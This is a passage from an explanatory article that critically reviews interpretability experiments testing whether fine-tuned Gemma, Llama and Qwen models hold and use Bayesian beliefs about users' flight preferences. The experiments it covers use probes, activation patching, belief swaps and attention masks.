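To test the second requirement, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the program's beliefs from the models' activations. For each feature, a probe predicted the probability of each of the five possible weights. In this experiment, the prior is the belief after four rounds, and the posterior is the belief after the fifth.

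| Quantity | Answer-trained | Bayes-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Prior (KL divergence, lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Posterior (KL divergence, lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Update (correlation, higher is better) | 0.53 | 0.59 |

For the prior, a probe that gave all five weights equal probability would have a divergence of about 0.66. In both trained models, the beliefs became readable between layers 15 and 25 of 42. Probes on the untuned model did little better than the uniform guess, so fine-tuning must have produced most of what the probes found in the trained models.

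The third row is the researchers' stand-in for the likelihood. They used the difference between the activations after rounds three and four to predict the change in the program's belief. But the likelihood of a choice is not the same as the change in belief it causes. And if a linear probe can recover the belief after each round, the difference between the activations will usually predict the difference between the beliefs. The row therefore adds little to the other two and doesn't show that the network represents a likelihood.

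The probes also treated the four features separately. Separate estimates are enough to make a recommendation, which needs only the average weights, but not to update. Suppose the user cares either only about price or only about duration. If the next choice shows that the user cares about price, the program can infer that duration doesn't matter. Separate beliefs about price and duration don't contain this connection. A model that updates exactly after each choice would need a joint belief about the features, which no one tested for.

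On conversations with random choices, the decoded beliefs were much too confident, with divergences of 0.52 and 0.58 for the Bayes-trained model. The divergences fell below 0.1 when the researchers flattened the probabilities by raising them to the power 0.2 and rescaling. The researchers suggest that the overconfidence came from training the probes on conversations without noise. That may be right, but this much flattening turns a probability of 0.8 into about 0.3 when the other four weights share the rest equally. The program's beliefs are flatter on these conversations, so almost any flattened belief would have come closer to them.

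Errors in the decoded belief did not predict errors in the model's choice probabilities. If the model uses its belief to choose, a worse belief should lead to worse choices, at least on average. A probe could also read the policy directly from the activations, and for the Bayes-trained model, the top-ranked flight in this decoded policy matched the program's 87% of the time. Errors in the decoded policy did predict errors in the actual one.

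Tsvilodub and colleagues reply that this doesn't show that the belief is irrelevant. A mistaken belief about price does no harm when one flight is better on every feature the user cares about, but even a small mistake can change the choice when two flights are nearly tied. The probes also add errors. Both points are reasonable, but they mean the probing results can't show whether the model uses the belief. The work on irrelevant verb tenses showed that a network can carry information it doesn't use.

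### Replacing a belief

For the third requirement, the researchers edited the belief and checked whether the recommendation changed accordingly. To make the model believe that a user liked short flights, for example, they took the 500 training conversations in which the program was most confident of this and averaged the model's activations. They then blended the average, *v*, into the activations *h* of a new conversation:

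$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,v$$

They did this at the token with the user's fourth choice and the 32 tokens after it, across eight layers, with *α* at 0.5. The matching edit in the Bayesian program set its belief about that feature to the extreme value. This edit changed the program's recommendation in 31% to 38% of conversations, depending on the feature.

The score, called balanced accuracy, is the average of two rates. The first is how often the model's recommendation changed to the same flight as the program's when the program's changed. The second is how often the model's recommendation stayed the same when the program's did. A model whose recommendation never changed would score 0.5.

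The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77, and no feature scored below 0.75. A random vector of the same length barely affected its answers. When an edit failed, the model usually kept its original recommendation. The edits that changed the program's belief the most changed the model's recommendation in 88% of the cases where they should have, compared with 66% for the edits that changed it the least. The edits worked in the middle layers but not in the upper ones, even though probes could still read the belief there. Later positions had presumably already collected the information they use by then.

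The answer-trained model scored only 0.52, or 0.54 in the paper's more detailed breakdown. Tsvilodub and colleagues infer that it doesn't use the beliefs it encodes. But they chose the layers, tokens and strength of the edit for the Bayes-trained model, and other settings might have worked better for the answer-trained one.

Editing one layer at one token had no effect, which the researchers take as a sign that the belief is spread over tokens and layers. Their trial runs suggest that the tokens matter more. At full strength, editing one layer across 32 tokens scored 0.746, while editing eight layers across four tokens scored 0.628. If the model stored its belief in one place after each round, a narrow edit there should have been enough. The results would make more sense if later positions read the evidence from many tokens.

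Putting the same vector into 33 different positions also creates activations that would never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* measured this problem for three common methods, including one based on average differences between activations. Edited activations were farther from natural ones than natural ones were from each other, even though the edits changed behaviour as intended. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a dispute over how often patching succeeds through a pathway that is inactive in normal use. The random-vector test shows that disturbing the activations is not enough to change the recommendations, but it can't rule out such a pathway.

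It is also unclear whether the average vector carries a belief about the user or a summary of the flights the user chose. In most conversations where the program is sure that a user likes short flights, the user chose short flights. The belief and the summary could therefore be nearly interchangeable for this task, as the counters and the posterior were in the coin-counting program.

### From beliefs to recommendations

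Qiu and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma to output the program's best estimate of the user's preferences, without training it to make recommendations. Recommendations calculated from the model's estimates were right 79% of the time, but the model's own recommendations were right only 55% of the time. When they trained it on both tasks, the figures were 79% and 78%.

Tsvilodub and colleagues used a similar comparison for their fourth requirement. They read each model's beliefs with probes, used those beliefs to calculate the exact expected utility of each flight, and picked the flight with the highest. If these picks match the Bayesian program's much more often than the model's own picks do, the model is failing to use some of the information the probes recovered.

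| Model | Version | Agreement using exact calculation | Gain over the model's own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Bayes-trained | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Answer-trained | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bayes-trained | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answer-trained | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bayes-trained | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Answer-trained | 0.74 | 0.06 |

In Gemma and Llama, the Bayes-trained model gains almost nothing, so the researchers describe it as being as Bayesian as its beliefs allow. That description doesn't fit Qwen, where the Bayes-trained model gains slightly more than the answer-trained one.

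It also depends on how well the probes read the beliefs, since a better probe might reveal more accurate beliefs and a larger gain. Even with similar agreement rates of 0.84 and 0.86, the calculation and the model could choose different flights in up to 30% of conversations. Their probabilities were fairly close for the Bayes-trained model (KL divergence of 0.106) but less so for the answer-trained one (0.354). The comparison can't show that the network calculates expected utilities, because they were calculated outside it.

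The researchers also swapped beliefs between the two versions of Gemma, using the same edit as before. Average vectors from the Bayes-trained model raised the answer-trained model's balanced accuracy from 0.52 to 0.61. The reverse swap lowered the Bayes-trained model's accuracy from 0.77 to 0.61. They conclude that the Bayes-trained model has better beliefs and uses them better, since its beliefs didn't raise the other model's accuracy to 0.77.

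This explanation is plausible and fits the gains in the table, but the two models might also store similar beliefs in slightly different forms. Their activations should be broadly comparable because both models started from the same weights. Still, a small mismatch could make an imported belief less effective, even if the receiving model used its own beliefs perfectly well.

### One round at a time or all at once

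Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried to find out how the Bayes-trained model forms its belief. They used attention masks, which stop some tokens from attending to others, to block the information that one of the two routes to the posterior would need.

The mask for sequential updating lets each recommendation attend only to feedback from the round just before it, not to earlier feedback. Older evidence can then reach the final recommendation only by being carried forward through each round, as it would be in a stored posterior. The mask for all-at-once updating lets the final recommendation attend to all the earlier flights and choices, but blocks attention between recommendations and feedback in the rounds before it. This prevents the model from building intermediate posteriors.

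| Condition | Agreement with the Bayesian program |
|---|---|
| No mask | 0.84 |
| Only all-at-once updating possible | 0.68 |
| Only sequential updating possible | 0.56 |
| Same number of tokens blocked at random | 0.28 to 0.38 |

The model's performance fell less when it could still gather all the evidence at the end, so the researchers conclude that it tends to update on all the evidence at once. Llama and Qwen showed the same order with smaller gaps. The depth of the network also supports this conclusion. Beliefs became readable only from about layer 15, so four successive updates of that length would need 60 layers, and Gemma has 42. Later updates might need fewer layers, however.

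The 0.56 is hard to interpret as even partial sequential updating, because a model that used only the latest round and passed nothing forward might well score about the same. After seeing a single round, the Bayesian program matches the user's choice 58% of the time, though the 0.56 measures agreement with the program rather than with the user.

The masks also create conditions that did not occur in training. A drop in accuracy can mean that the mask blocked a route the model relies on, or that the unfamiliar pattern disturbed the rest of the computation. Random blocking shows that the masks preserve important information, but not that they are equally disruptive in other ways. For this reason, *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) uses a gentler method that always leaves the first and current tokens visible, so that the model still functions fairly normally. Researchers could check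 the masks by applying them to small networks built to update in one way or the other. Even without that check, the loss of 16 points under the all-at-once mask suggests that the model doesn't rely purely on that route, or that masking itself lowers accuracy.

### Is the model a genuine Bayesian?

Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the Bayes-trained model meets the first two requirements and partly meets the other two, and that it is "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker". They judge that the answer-trained model meets only the first two.

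The model isn't an exact copy of the Bayesian program, because it disagrees with the program in 16% of conversations. But many of these are close calls, where a small error anywhere in the calculation would change the answer. The model also seems to allow for users' mistakes, which the program does not. A model that carries out Bayes' rule approximately could still differ from the program in both ways. Qiu and colleagues found a more systematic difference. As the user's choices became more informative, the Bayes-trained model's beliefs improved only up to a point, while the program's kept improving. They conclude that the model "only approximates" Bayesian reasoning. But they measured its beliefs by asking it to state them, so the difference could come from a failure to report beliefs, a failure to update them, or both.

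The imperfect patching score is weaker evidence against the model, because the score depends partly on the strength of the edit. In the trial runs, raising *α* from 0.5 to 1 increased the share of recommendations that changed correctly from 82% to 96%, but reduced the share that correctly stayed the same from 85% to 77%. Overwriting 33 positions with one vector must also destroy some information unrelated to the belief, so even a model that relied entirely on its beliefs might not score 1.

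After Bayesian training, Qwen's beliefs are readable and its recommendations improved from 37% to 68%, but patching its beliefs had almost no effect. Qiu and colleagues had also found that the flights implied by Qwen's stated beliefs matched its own recommendations only 35% of the time, compared with 81% for Gemma. Qwen may have learned to recommend flights without using these beliefs. The same training can therefore produce Bayesian-looking choices without the evidence of belief use found in Gemma, so we can't assume that one model's results hold for another. All of these results also come from a single, highly structured task.

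The experiments don't settle whether Gemma is Bayesian in the most demanding sense. Every patch changed the belief after the fourth choice, and the model then made its recommendation without seeing any new evidence. This tests whether the model acts on a belief, but not whether it combines a belief with evidence as Bayes' rule requires. The verdict is therefore fair only if it means that nobody has shown the model to be a genuine Bayesian.

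To test sequential updating, researchers could edit the model's belief after round two and then show it two more choices. The edit would not affect a model that recomputes the posterior from all the evidence each time, even if that model followed Bayes' rule perfectly. For that kind of model, researchers would have to change the prior instead, for instance by saying at the start that nine in ten users prefer late departures, and check whether the recommendations shift by the right amount as the choices come in.
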